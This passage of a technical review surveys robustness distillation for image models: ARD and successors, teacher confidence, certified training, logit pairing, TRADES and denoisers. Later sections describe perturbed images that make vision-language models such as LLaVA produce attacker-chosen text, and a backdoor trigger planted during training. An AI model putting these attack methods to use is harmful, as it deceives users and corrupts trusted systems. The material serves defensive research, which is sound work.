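A confident teacher trains the student in almost the same way as a hard label does, while an uncertain teacher has a much weaker effect. With the confident teacher's soft targets, however, the loss is lowest when the student's logit for car is 3 above its logit for truck, as in the teacher, whereas with a hard label the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

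With the robust ResNet-18 as teacher, ARD gave MobileNetV2 50.22% robust accuracy, compared with 38.21% from clean distillation. It also worked where clean distillation had failed. On CIFAR-100, a student of the WideResNet reached 27.64%, close to its teacher's 28.36%, but only with a small weight on the labels. A CIFAR-10 student of the TRADES WideResNet lost less than half a percentage point of robust accuracy when the attack was lengthened to 1,000 PGD steps.

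Goldblum's group tried other combinations of inputs and targets. Using the teacher's output on the attacked image as the target lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Adding a clean distillation term raised clean accuracy slightly but sharply reduced robust accuracy. Adding the correct label as a second target for attacked images also made the student less robust.

### What the teacher adds to adversarial training

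An ARD student trains on attacked images, so it would gain some robustness from any sensible target. Goldblum's group measured this gain by running ARD with an ordinary teacher. All the networks in this table are MobileNetV2s trained on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean (%) | Under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean distillation from a robust ResNet-18 | 76.86 | 38.21 |
| ARD from an ordinary ResNet-18 | 84.18 | 44.61 |
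| Adversarial training without a teacher | 80.50 | 46.90 |
| ARD from a robust ResNet-18 | 79.47 | 50.22 |

The ordinary teacher had 0% robust accuracy, yet its student reached 44.61%, so that robustness must have come from training on attacked images. Replacing the ordinary teacher with a robust one raised the student's robust accuracy by 5.6 points, which put it 3.3 points above adversarial training alone. Most of an ARD student's robustness therefore comes from adversarial training, and the robust teacher adds a smaller but useful amount.

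The student was also more robust than its teacher, which had only 44.46% robust accuracy. The teacher was weak for its size, which makes this result less surprising. Adversarial training alone had given the much smaller MobileNetV2 46.90%.

A teacher can help even when it is no bigger than its student. When Goldblum's group used ARD to distill a robust ResNet-18 into a new ResNet-18, robust accuracy rose from 44.46% to 51.21%. The same experiment with MobileNetV2 raised it from 46.90% to 47.95%. Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Soft targets can limit this, which may explain part of the gain.

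ARD takes as long as adversarial training because both run an attack at every step. A faster version updates the attack and the student's weights from the same gradient computation. In about 5 hours, it trained a student to 37.07% robust accuracy, compared with 23.13% for similarly accelerated adversarial training without a teacher.

### How later methods changed the loss

RSLAD removes the correct labels from the student's training and uses the teacher's soft targets throughout. Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025), in *ProARD*, give its loss as

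$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x),\,T(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x+\delta),\,T(x)\big)$$

where $S$ and $T$ are now the student's and teacher's output distributions. The attack is different too. It looks for the $\delta$ that moves the student's output furthest from the teacher's clean output, instead of the one that most increases the loss on the label. *ProARD* uses RSLAD to train one adjustable network from which a developer can extract students of many sizes without retraining.

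Three other methods use the teacher differently:

- IAD gives the teacher less weight when it seems unreliable on attacked images.
- AdaAD includes the teacher in the search for $\delta$, so the attack depends on both networks.
- IGDM also passes on information about the teacher's gradients, which it matches indirectly.

*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) compared these methods using a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10. The table shows the student's accuracy under AutoAttack with each of two teachers. Without a teacher, the same network reached 40.85% with standard adversarial training and 46.46% with TRADES.

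| Method | Teacher with 57.71% robust accuracy | Teacher with 73.71% robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 48.78 | 41.66 |
| IAD | 48.67 | 41.80 |
| RSLAD | 50.58 | 44.42 |
| AdaAD | 52.43 | 44.55 |
| IGDM | 52.55 | 44.94 |

Changing the teacher made a bigger difference than changing the method. AdaAD and IGDM improved on ARD by almost 4 points with the less robust teacher. All five methods did worse with the more robust teacher, and none matched TRADES, which needs no teacher.

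Researchers are still refining the attack used in training. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) optimises two perturbed versions of each image, one adversarial to the student and one favourable to the teacher. It reports the highest AutoAttack accuracy among the student methods it compares on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### Why a stronger teacher can make a worse student

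The RSLAD paper had already noted that students improve with stronger teachers only up to a point and then get worse. It called this robust saturation and attributed it to a capacity gap like the one Cho and Hariharan had reported for ordinary distillation.

Lee and Chung's 2025 paper shows that capacity cannot be the only explanation. The table gives results for four published teachers, each paired with a ResNet-18 student trained by RSLAD. Each teacher is named after the first author of the paper that introduced it, and the numbers after "WRN" are the depth and width of a WideResNet. Overfitting is the drop in the student's robust accuracy from its peak to the end of training.

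| Teacher | Teacher under AutoAttack (%) | Student under AutoAttack (%) | Overfitting (points) | Transferable images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, WRN-34-10 | 56.94 | 52.21 | 0.15 | 98.1 |
| Rebuffi, WRN-70-16 | 64.20 | 50.94 | 0.20 | 67.7 |
| Gowal, WRN-28-10 | 63.38 | 41.08 | 7.01 | 14.9 |
| Bartoldson, WRN-94-16 | 73.71 | 44.07 | 5.44 | 19.9 |

Gowal's teacher is the smallest of the four and produced the worst student. Rebuffi's teacher is much larger and about as robust as Gowal's, but its student was almost 10 points better.

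On adversarial images made to fool the student, Gowal's and Bartoldson's teachers usually still gave the correct class a probability of almost 1, while the other two teachers gave it a lower probability. To test whether this confidence mattered, Lee and Chung mixed the correct labels, in increasing proportions, into the outputs of Rebuffi's teacher. As the targets became more confident, the student's predictions under attack varied more from one training set to another. Students whose predictions varied more also overfitted more.

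Lee and Chung traced the confidence to a lack of transferable adversarial examples. An attack on the student transfers if it also affects the teacher. More precisely, let $\delta_S$ be the attack on the student and $\delta_T$ the attack on the teacher. An image counts as transferable if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x)\big) \ge \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

The teacher's output on an image attacked to fool the student must be at least as close to its output on the same image attacked to fool the teacher as to its output on the clean image. When the student's attack does not transfer to the teacher, the teacher makes a confident prediction on an image that is hard for the student.

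The last column of the table shows the share of training images that met this condition. In one experiment, a student trained on 4,839 transferable images reached 44.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. One trained on the other 45,161 images reached 43.05%, and one trained on all 50,000 reached 44.42%. The transferable images were much more useful per image, but discarding the rest still lowered accuracy by 0.42 points.

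Lee and Chung weighted each image by the entropy of the teacher's output on its attacked version, instead of discarding images, so those on which the teacher was uncertain counted for more. With the more robust teacher (73.71%), this raised the student's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.94% with IGDM, the method it builds on, to 50.34%. That was still about 2 points below IGDM's result with the less robust teacher.

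### Images that the student cannot learn

Transferability predicts which teachers will fail but does not explain why a teacher's confident answers would harm the student. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) argue that the harm comes from training images the student cannot learn to classify robustly.

To find these images, they trained 60 models of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. They took each model at its peak robust accuracy and attacked all 50,000 training images. They counted an image as unlearnable if all 60 models got it wrong. There were 8,979 such images for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WRN-34-10. Since larger networks can learn many of these images, the problem is not simply that they are mislabelled or corrupt. The number also depends on the attack limit. At 2/255, ResNet-18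 had only 38 unlearnable images.

If training continues past the peak, the network memorises many of the unlearnable images. Lee and Chung showed this by shuffling those images' labels and running adversarial training on a ResNet-18. The network still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the shuffled labels, and its robust accuracy on the test set declined just as it had with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images harmed test robustness far more. The network was therefore learning little of general use from the unlearnable images, even when their labels were correct.

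The theory describes this process in a small network with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each example $X$ consists of several patches. One patch contains the signal and the others contain random noise. In most examples, the signal is a feature $u$ multiplied by $y$ and a constant. In a few unlearnable examples, it is a different feature $v$ instead. The student has two layers:

$$f(X) = \sum_r \sum_p \big[\phi(w_r \cdot x_p) - \phi(-w_r \cdot x_p)\big], \qquad \phi(z) = \max(0,z)^3$$

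where $x_p$ is a patch and $w_r$ is one of the student's weight vectors. Lee and Chung force every $w_r$ to be at right angles to $v$, so the student cannot detect that feature. They then compare two teachers. Both are confident and correct on the learnable examples. On the unlearnable ones, one teacher detects $v$ and is confident, while the other gives each class a probability of one half.

Let $m$ be the student's margin on an attacked example, meaning its output multiplied by $y$, and let $m_T$ be the teacher's margin on the clean example. With the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns a margin into a probability, the gradient of the distillation loss is

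$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m} = \sigma(m) - \sigma(m_T)$$

On an unlearnable example, the student starts with a margin near 0, so $\sigma(m)$ is about one half. The uncertain teacher also gives one half, so the gradient is close to zero and the student barely changes. The confident teacher gives a value close to 1, so the gradient is about −0.5 and training keeps increasing the student's margin. Because the student cannot use $v$, it can only increase the margin by memorising the noise in that example. An attacker can then add the memorised noise pattern to a new image and overpower the real signal.

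Lee and Chung proved that, with high probability, the student learns the useful feature $u$ from either teacher. With the uncertain teacher, the student's error on attacked test examples tends to zero. With the confident teacher, that error is at least about one half, no better than guessing. Adversarial training on hard labels fails in the same way when there are unlearnable examples, but succeeds without them.

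The proof depends on strong assumptions. The student cannot detect $v$ because the researchers built it that way, whereas a real network's limits emerge during training. The unlearnable examples are very rare, and the dimension of the data must be at least roughly the square of the number of training examples. The confident teacher's margin must also be extremely large. Attacks during training can change only the signal patch, and the test includes only learnable examples. The guarantee for the uncertain teacher holds only for a limited training time, although this is longer than the confident teacher's student takes to memorise the noise. The theorem shows that a confident teacher can ruin a student in this way, but not that this is the main reason real students fail.

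Experiments support the theory beyond these conditions. A simulation with 200 examples in 100 dimensions, far fewer dimensions than the proof requires, gave the predicted result. On CIFAR-10, Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of a learnable training set with unlearnable images. As they replaced more, the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 student fell with Gowal's confident teacher but stayed stable with Chen's uncertain one.

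### Choosing a teacher by its uncertainty

The theory suggests choosing a teacher that is uncertain about the images its student cannot learn. Training 60 models to find those images would take a lot of compute, so Lee and Chung use the best checkpoint of a single adversarially trained model. They collect the training images that this model gets wrong under attack, then measure the average entropy of each candidate teacher's outputs on attacked versions of those images. Across 19 published robust models used as teachers, this average entropy correlated above 0.9 with the robust accuracy of their students. The teachers' own robust accuracy predicted their students' robust accuracy poorly.

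The next experiment tested two teachers, one confident and one uncertain, with five distillation methods (ARD, IAD, RSLAD, AdaAD and IGDM). On the unlearnable images, the confident teacher had an average entropy of 0.059 and the uncertain one had 1.882, where the maximum for ten classes is 2.30. The confident teacher was itself more robust, with 66.10% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 57.71% for the uncertain one.

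| Average over five methods | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Student, clean images (%) | 84.33 | 85.10 |
| Student, PGD (%) | 42.46 | 54.97 |
| Student, AutoAttack (%) | 40.68 | 50.59 |
| Drop from peak PGD accuracy (points) | 7.23 | 0.53 |

Every method did better with the uncertain teacher. The lowest accuracy under AutoAttack with that teacher was 48.66%, which is higher than the best accuracy with the confident teacher, 43.91%.

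Overfitting accounts for only part of this difference. At the end of training, the two groups of students were 12.5 points apart under PGD. Adding back what each group lost after its peak reduces the gap to 5.8 points, so stopping training at the right time would remove about half of it. The remaining gap could have causes other than confidence, since the teachers also differ in architecture and training data (the confident one, for example, trained on 100 million synthetic images). The experiment that mixed labels into one teacher's outputs is cleaner evidence that confidence matters, but it does not show how much of the gap confidence explains.

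The teacher's uncertainty matters less when the attack is weaker. At the 2/255 limit, where almost every image is learnable, students of four teachers with very different entropies had robust accuracies within 2 points of one another. At 8/255, the students' accuracies differed by more than 13 points. High entropy would not be enough, because a teacher that was uncertain about every image would be useless. Lee and Chung considered only teachers more robust than the student could become through adversarial training alone.

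### Distillation for certified robustness

AutoAttack can show that a network is vulnerable, but it cannot prove that a network is safe. A verifier can prove that a particular image is safe, meaning that no perturbation within the limit changes the predicted class. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are both correctly classified and proved safe. Ordinary adversarial training produces networks that are very hard to verify. For each of Melis and colleagues' robust teachers, the verifier could not prove any of the first ten images safe in 1,000 seconds.

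Certified training makes verification easier, often by using interval bound propagation (IBP). This method replaces each pixel value with the range of values that an attacker could give it, then calculates the range of possible outputs from every layer. If a layer receives a range with centre $\mu$ and radius $r$, its linear part produces

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. For example, take two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.2 and an attack limit of 0.1. A unit with weights 2 and −1 and no added constant has a centre of 0.8 and a radius of 0.3, so its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. At the last layer, training uses the lowest possible logit for the correct class and the highest possible logits for the others. The resulting loss is at least as high as the loss under any real attack. PGD gives a lower limit on the worst possible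 loss.

Many of the best certified training methods combine these upper and lower limits. Melis and colleagues replaced the adversarial training part with distillation from a robust teacher:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x+\delta)\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

AD-CERT differs from the earlier method MTL-IBP mainly in that, for attacked images, it uses the teacher's soft targets instead of the correct label. Comparing the two gives an estimate of what the teacher adds. The table also includes CC-DIST, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), which matches the teacher's features instead of its outputs. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

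| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 (%) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 (%) | TinyImageNet, 1/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, no teacher | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |

The teacher added less than 0.7 points of certified accuracy in each case. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, it also raised clean accuracy by 4 points with AD-CERT and almost 8 with CC-DIST. The certified robustness came almost entirely from IBP, as expected, since the teacher itself could not be verified.

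Melis and colleagues also reran CC-DIST in their own set-up, where AD-CERT's certified accuracy was up to 5.4 points higher. This probably overstates the difference, because they used a new teacher and settings chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-DIST's certified accuracy at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 fell to 59.80%, from the 64.60% that De Palma had reported.

Certified robustness still comes with a large loss of accuracy at larger attack limits. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, AD-CERT's teacher classified 73.55% of clean images correctly, but its student only 53.69%. SortNet, a specialised architecture trained without a teacher, achieved higher certified accuracy than the student at this limit, at 40.39%.

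### Comparison with the best adversarially trained models

The leading models on RobustBench use adversarial training with very large networks and many synthetic images. The leaderboard ranks models by the lowest accuracy found in any accepted evaluation. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the top model has 73.71% robust accuracy and trained on 300 million synthetic images. The second-ranked model has 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. The two entries with "distillation" in their names use a method called low temperature distillation and rank 41st and 51st, with 57.71% and 56.94%. These two models are also the teachers that worked so well in Lee and Chung's experiments.

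Comparing networks of similar size is a fairer test of distillation. The best distilled ResNet-18 in Lee and Chung's two papers has 52.73% robust accuracy. The best ResNet-18 on RobustBench that was adversarially trained without extra or synthetic images has 52.48%, thanks to better data augmentation. A network of about the same size that trained on 100 million synthetic images has 58.50%. Distillation therefore matches the best training on the original images at this size, but more data has brought a larger gain. Lee and Chung's students trained only on the original images, so it is unclear from these results how much distillation would add to training on synthetic data.

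The teacher's contribution is clearer on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, the most robust model on RobustBench has 42.66% robust accuracy. With that model as teacher, Lee and Chung's weighted method gave a ResNet-18 27.58%, compared with 22.32% for TRADES without a teacher. On TinyImageNet, even plain ARD reached 19.90%, compared with 13.33% for TRADES. The weighted method raised this to 23.42%, still below the 31.30% of its much larger teacher.

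## What has feature matching achieved in defences for image models?

Defences for image models can also train a network to respond the same way to clean and attacked images, or to match a teacher's hidden features. Some of these defences failed completely, but one introduced the loss used to train the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial training gives a network the correct label for an attacked photograph of a cat, but no information about which photograph the attack started from. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added this information with an extra term:

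$$L = J + \lambda\,\|z(x) - z(x')\|^2$$

$J$ is the usual cross-entropy on clean images $x$ and attacked images $x'$, and $z$ stands for the logits. The network being trained produces both sets of logits. Kannan and colleagues compared the effect to distillation in both directions between clean and attacked images. They also suggested pairing hidden features as a next step.

On ImageNet, a network trained with the pairing term had 27.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without it. The attacks were designed to make the network predict a particular wrong class. They took at most ten steps and could change each colour value by up to 16/255.

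Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the ImageNet model that Kannan's group had released. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack made the model predict the attacker's chosen class 98.6% of the time. The loss around many images had become bumpier, so PGD needed more steps to find adversarial examples, which still existed. Kannan's group accepted the result for the released model and said that its published figures came from other models, which it had not released.

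Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, retested the idea more broadly, on their own networks and a released one. The table shows accuracy under a short attack (10 steps from one starting point) and a strong one (400 steps from each of 100 starting points), both with a limit of 16/255. "Half" means that half the images in each batch were attacked ones.

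| Training | CIFAR-10, short (%) | CIFAR-10, strong (%) | Tiny ImageNet, short (%) | Tiny ImageNet, strong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing, with labels on clean images only | 23.6 | 10.7 | 17.2 | 0.8 |
| Half adversarial training | 18.6 | 7.3 | 25.1 | 9.4 |
| Half adversarial training with pairing | 21.8 | 10.5 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Full adversarial training | 16.0 | 6.7 | 25.5 | 16.3 |
| Full adversarial training with pairing | 19.0 | 6.4 | 25.4 | 16.5 |

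Logit pairing added three or four points when half the training examples were adversarial, and almost nothing when all of them were. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether even the larger gains were real or came from a distorted loss surface.

Kannan's group had also proposed a version that needs less computation, which pairs the logits of two random clean images, usually from different classes. This loss uses no adversarial examples, yet it seemed to work on MNIST, where Mosbach and colleagues measured 62.4% accuracy under the standard PGD test. When they ran the attack with larger steps and 10,000 restarts, accuracy fell to 4.1%.

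### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed TRADES a year later. As mentioned earlier, it adds a KL divergence between the network's clean and attacked outputs to the usual loss on clean images:

$$L = H\big(y,\,q(x)\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,q(x+\delta)\big)$$

During training, the attack searches for the $\delta$ that maximises this same KL divergence. It has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at $\delta = 0$.

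The loss follows from splitting a classifier's errors under attack into images it gets wrong even without an attack and images it gets right that lie within $\varepsilon$ of a decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for two classes, a loss of this form gives an upper bound on the error rate under attack minus the lowest possible clean error rate.

They also constructed a case in which the two kinds of error conflict. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates from one interval of width $\varepsilon$ to the next. A classifier that learns every interval makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can always push an input into the next interval. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. As $\beta$ grows, the loss increasingly favours the constant classifier.

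Real networks show a milder version of this trade-off. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with different values of $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, clean accuracy was 91.3% and accuracy under PGD was 26.5%. At 1, they were 87.0% and 44.7%, and at 5 they were 81.7% and 50.6%.

TRADES has held up much better than logit pairing. A larger network trained with $\beta = 6$ kept 56.43% accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD, and Croce and Hein later measured 53.08% with AutoAttack. That is 9 points higher than the result for the network from Mądry's group, which has the same architecture and was tested at almost the same perturbation limit. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* used the TRADES loss with $\beta = 5$ to train its record model. The paper projects that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% with this recipe, even with unlimited,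 perfectly realistic training images.

Some TRADES runs do fail, however. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 with identical settings except for the random seed. One network scored 24.4% under PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another scored higher under PGD, at 28.7%, but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. The gradient-free part of AutoAttack did more damage than PGD, which is a sign of gradient masking.

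A low $\beta$ made the problem much more common. With a batch size of 256, it appeared in all ten CIFAR-100 runs at $\beta = 1$, seven of ten at $\beta = 3$ and none at $\beta = 6$. On CIFAR-10 it appeared in one of 18 runs, at $\beta = 1$. In a failing run that Li and colleagues examined closely, the attacks used for training stopped working, and at times the network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones. Adding noise to a few batches whenever a warning measure rose increased average AutoAttack accuracy in failing runs from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in normal runs.

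### Why such similar losses had different results

Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that logit pairing applies the label loss to clean images, whereas standard adversarial training applies it only to attacked ones. This difference cannot be the main reason logit pairing failed, because TRADES also uses labels only on clean images.

The attack used in training is a more likely reason. TRADES searches for the input on which the matching term is largest and then reduces the term there. Logit pairing reduces its matching term on inputs that an attack chose for a different purpose. On ImageNet, the attack aimed to produce one particular wrong class, so training could miss other damaging changes to the image. Mosbach's results fit this explanation. Pairing with labels on clean images left 0.8% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, where the training attacks aimed at the least likely class, and 10.7% on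 CIFAR-10, where they apparently had no target. The datasets differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The choice of distance may also matter. In the earlier car example, the clean logits were 4, 1 and −2 and the attacked ones 1, 2 and 0, a squared distance of 14. If the network halves all its logits, the distance falls to 3.5, but the network still classifies the attacked photograph as a garbage truck. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) argues that logit pairing works partly by limiting the size of the logits. The same explanation fits the pairing of random images, since shrinking the logits is an easy way to bring those of unrelated images closer together. TRADES has the same weakness, because halving the logits also lowers the KL divergence, from 1.16 to 0.49.

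Differences in testing explain part of the contrast. Kannan's group tried a KL version with an attack that maximised the divergence, much like TRADES, and found that logit pairing did better on MNIST. Testing with a short attack could therefore put the two methods in the wrong order. The ImageNet task was also harder, with 1,000 classes and twice the perturbation limit. None of these experiments changed only the distance or only the training attack, so they can't show how much each contributed.

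The target in TRADES can also come from another model. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version in which an ordinary, separately trained network supplies the target for unlabelled images. That part of the loss is then a form of distillation, similar to ARD.

### A denoiser guided by hidden features

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) left the classifier unchanged and placed a second network, a denoiser, in front of it to clean each image. They first trained the denoiser to restore the original pixels. Against attacks with a limit of 16/255, it removed more than 60% of the pixel error, but the classifier's accuracy stayed at about 14%. The small error that remained grew as it passed through the classifier's layers.

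They therefore compared what the frozen classifier computes from the two images:

$$L = \big\|f_l(D(x')) - f_l(x)\big\|_1$$

Here $D$ is the denoiser and $f_l$ gives the classifier's activations at layer $l$. One version matched activations at the last convolutional layer, and another matched the logits. The classifier never changes, so the target is reliable, and the method requires no labels. It won a NIPS competition for defences.

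The defence's weakness came from the attacks used to train and test it. Liao and colleagues made their training images in advance by attacking undefended classifiers, and their "white-box" tests also ignored the denoiser. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) treated the denoiser and classifier as one network and ran ordinary PGD through both. Accuracy fell to 0% with perturbations limited to 4/255, and every attempt to make the classifier predict a chosen class succeeded. The denoiser had learned to remove the kinds of perturbations in its training images, but its training did not prevent attackers from finding new ones.

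### Hidden features from a robust teacher

A student can also learn from a robust teacher's hidden features. Two methods do this without attacking the student during training, so they take less compute than adversarial training. *MixACM* (2021) trains the student to match the teacher's maps of active channels on blended pairs of clean images. *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* (2022) trains the student to match the teacher's features near the end of the network. Both papers report that students become substantially more robust. But neither loss directly constrains the student's response to attacked images, and distilling outputs on clean images gave very uneven results in experiments by Goldblum's group and by Melis and colleagues.

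Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, attack the student at every step. They build on information bottleneck distillation (IBD), named after the principle that a network should keep the information it needs for the label and discard the rest. IBD matches a robust teacher's outputs and adds a feature loss on attacked images:

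$$L_{\text{feat}} = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\,\big\|t_i(x') - s_j(x')\big\|^2$$

The features $t_i$ come from the teacher's layer $i$ and $s_j$ from the student's layer $j$, after a transformation that makes them comparable. The learned weights $a_{ij}$ determine which layers to pair, so the developer doesn't have to choose them.

Takahashi and colleagues added an ordinary teacher to recover some clean accuracy. In their "joint" version, the ordinary teacher supplies outputs and features for clean images, while the robust teacher supplies them for attacked ones. B-MTARD also uses two teachers but matches only their outputs. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 students.

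| Method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no teacher | 83.51 / 49.75 | 57.37 / 24.94 |
| ARD | 84.02 / 50.28 | 59.08 / 27.26 |
| RSLAD | 83.40 / 51.49 | 58.05 / 28.39 |
| B-MTARD | 89.52 / 45.12 | 65.25 / 23.06 |
| IBD, one teacher | 83.62 / 51.78 | 58.28 / 29.04 |
| Joint version, two teachers | 84.02 / 51.89 | 59.45 / 28.79 |

On CIFAR-10, the joint version's accuracy under attack is 0.11 points higher than IBD's, a difference of 11 images out of 10,000. Giving clean images slightly more weight raised IBD's accuracy under attack to 52.07%, above the joint version's. The second teacher therefore mainly improves accuracy on clean images, by about 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100, and makes training take about 1.5 times as long.

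Feature matching adds only a little to output matching. IBD's robust accuracy is 0.3 points higher than RSLAD's on CIFAR-10 and 0.65 points higher on CIFAR-100. The learned pairing of layers may not be important. In one set-up, the pairing weights became equal after about a dozen passes through the data, and removing the pairing module raised IBD's robust accuracy from 51.81% to 51.93%.

### Robust CLIP encoders

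Matching hidden features has a clearer purpose when other systems use those features directly. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that give a picture and its caption similar vectors, called embeddings. Vision-language models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use CLIP's image encoder to process pictures. An attacker who slightly alters a picture can therefore control what these models write about it, for instance to spread false information to users who don't notice the change.

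Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, made the encoder robust without changing the language model. Their method, FARE, starts from a copy of the original encoder and trains it with this loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\big\|^2\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the encoder being trained and $\phi_0$ is the frozen original. PGD searches for the perturbation that moves $\phi$'s embedding of the perturbed image furthest from $\phi_0$'s embedding of the clean image. Training then updates $\phi$ to reduce that distance. FARE needs no labels or captions.

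This is the mixed comparison described earlier, in which both the model and the input differ. FARE doesn't strictly need a separate term to preserve clean behaviour, because $\delta = 0$ is one of the allowed perturbations:

$$\big\|\phi(x) - \phi_0(x)\big\|^2 \le \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\big\|^2$$

If the maximum is small, the new encoder must be close to the old one on clean pictures as well. In practice the maximum never reaches zero, so some drift remains.

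A small distance also protects CLIP's own classifications. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with the embedding $w$ of a phrase such as "a photo of a car", using the cosine of the angle between them. For any $w$,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x+\delta), w) - \cos(\phi_0(x), w)\big| \le \frac{2\,\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\|}{\|\phi_0(x)\|}$$

For example, if the original embedding has length 10 and the attack moves the new one no further than 0.5 from it, the cosine with any phrase can change by at most 0.1. This includes phrases not used in training.

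An earlier method, TeCoA, used adversarial training with ImageNet labels instead. Its loss depends only on how an image's embedding compares with the embeddings of the ImageNet class names, so the embedding can move in other directions without penalty. A language model may rely on those directions to read a sign or count objects. FARE penalises movement in every direction, and Schlarmann and colleagues found that vision-language models kept more of their normal performance with a FARE encoder than with a TeCoA one.

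The new encoder replaced the original in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo without either model being retrained. Attacks on the whole system then did far less damage than with the original encoder. Altered images that had made LLaVA produce a sentence chosen by the attacker no longer worked at the small perturbation limits tested.

This is a stronger test than the denoiser's original one, because the attacker could use gradients from the defended system. But the protection covers only small changes to a picture, and someone who uploads their own picture has no reason to keep the changes small. Because FARE preserves the embeddings of clean pictures, it also offers no defence against visible written instructions in a picture.

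Later methods change different parts of this design:

- *LORE* (2025) adds an explicit constraint that keeps clean embeddings close to the originals throughout training.
- *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) applies the same idea to CLIP's text encoder, where the attacker changes characters instead of pixels.
- *Double Visual Defense* (2025) gives up the frozen target. It trains CLIP adversarially from the start on a very large dataset, then continues adversarial training when it connects the encoder to a language model.

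*Double Visual Defense* reports much better robustness than fine-tuning an existing encoder achieves. Matching the features of a frozen copy is therefore mainly a way to make an existing encoder more robust with little compute, while keeping it compatible with the systems already built on it.

### Removing backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a network during training. For example, the attacker adds a small yellow square, called the trigger, to some training images and labels them all "car". The trained network then works normally on ordinary images but classifies images with the square as cars.

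*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) tries to remove a backdoor using a small set of clean images. The developer first fine-tunes a copy of the suspect network on these images, which weakens the backdoor somewhat. The copy becomes the teacher and the original network becomes the student. The student trains on the same clean images with the loss

$$L = H(y, q) + \beta \sum_l \left\|\frac{A_T^l}{\|A_T^l\|} - \frac{A_S^l}{\|A_S^l\|}\right\|$$

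where $A_T^l$ and $A_S^l$ are the teacher's and student's attention maps at layer $l$, as in attention transfer. Li and colleagues reported that 5% of the clean training data was enough to remove the backdoors they tested with little loss of accuracy.

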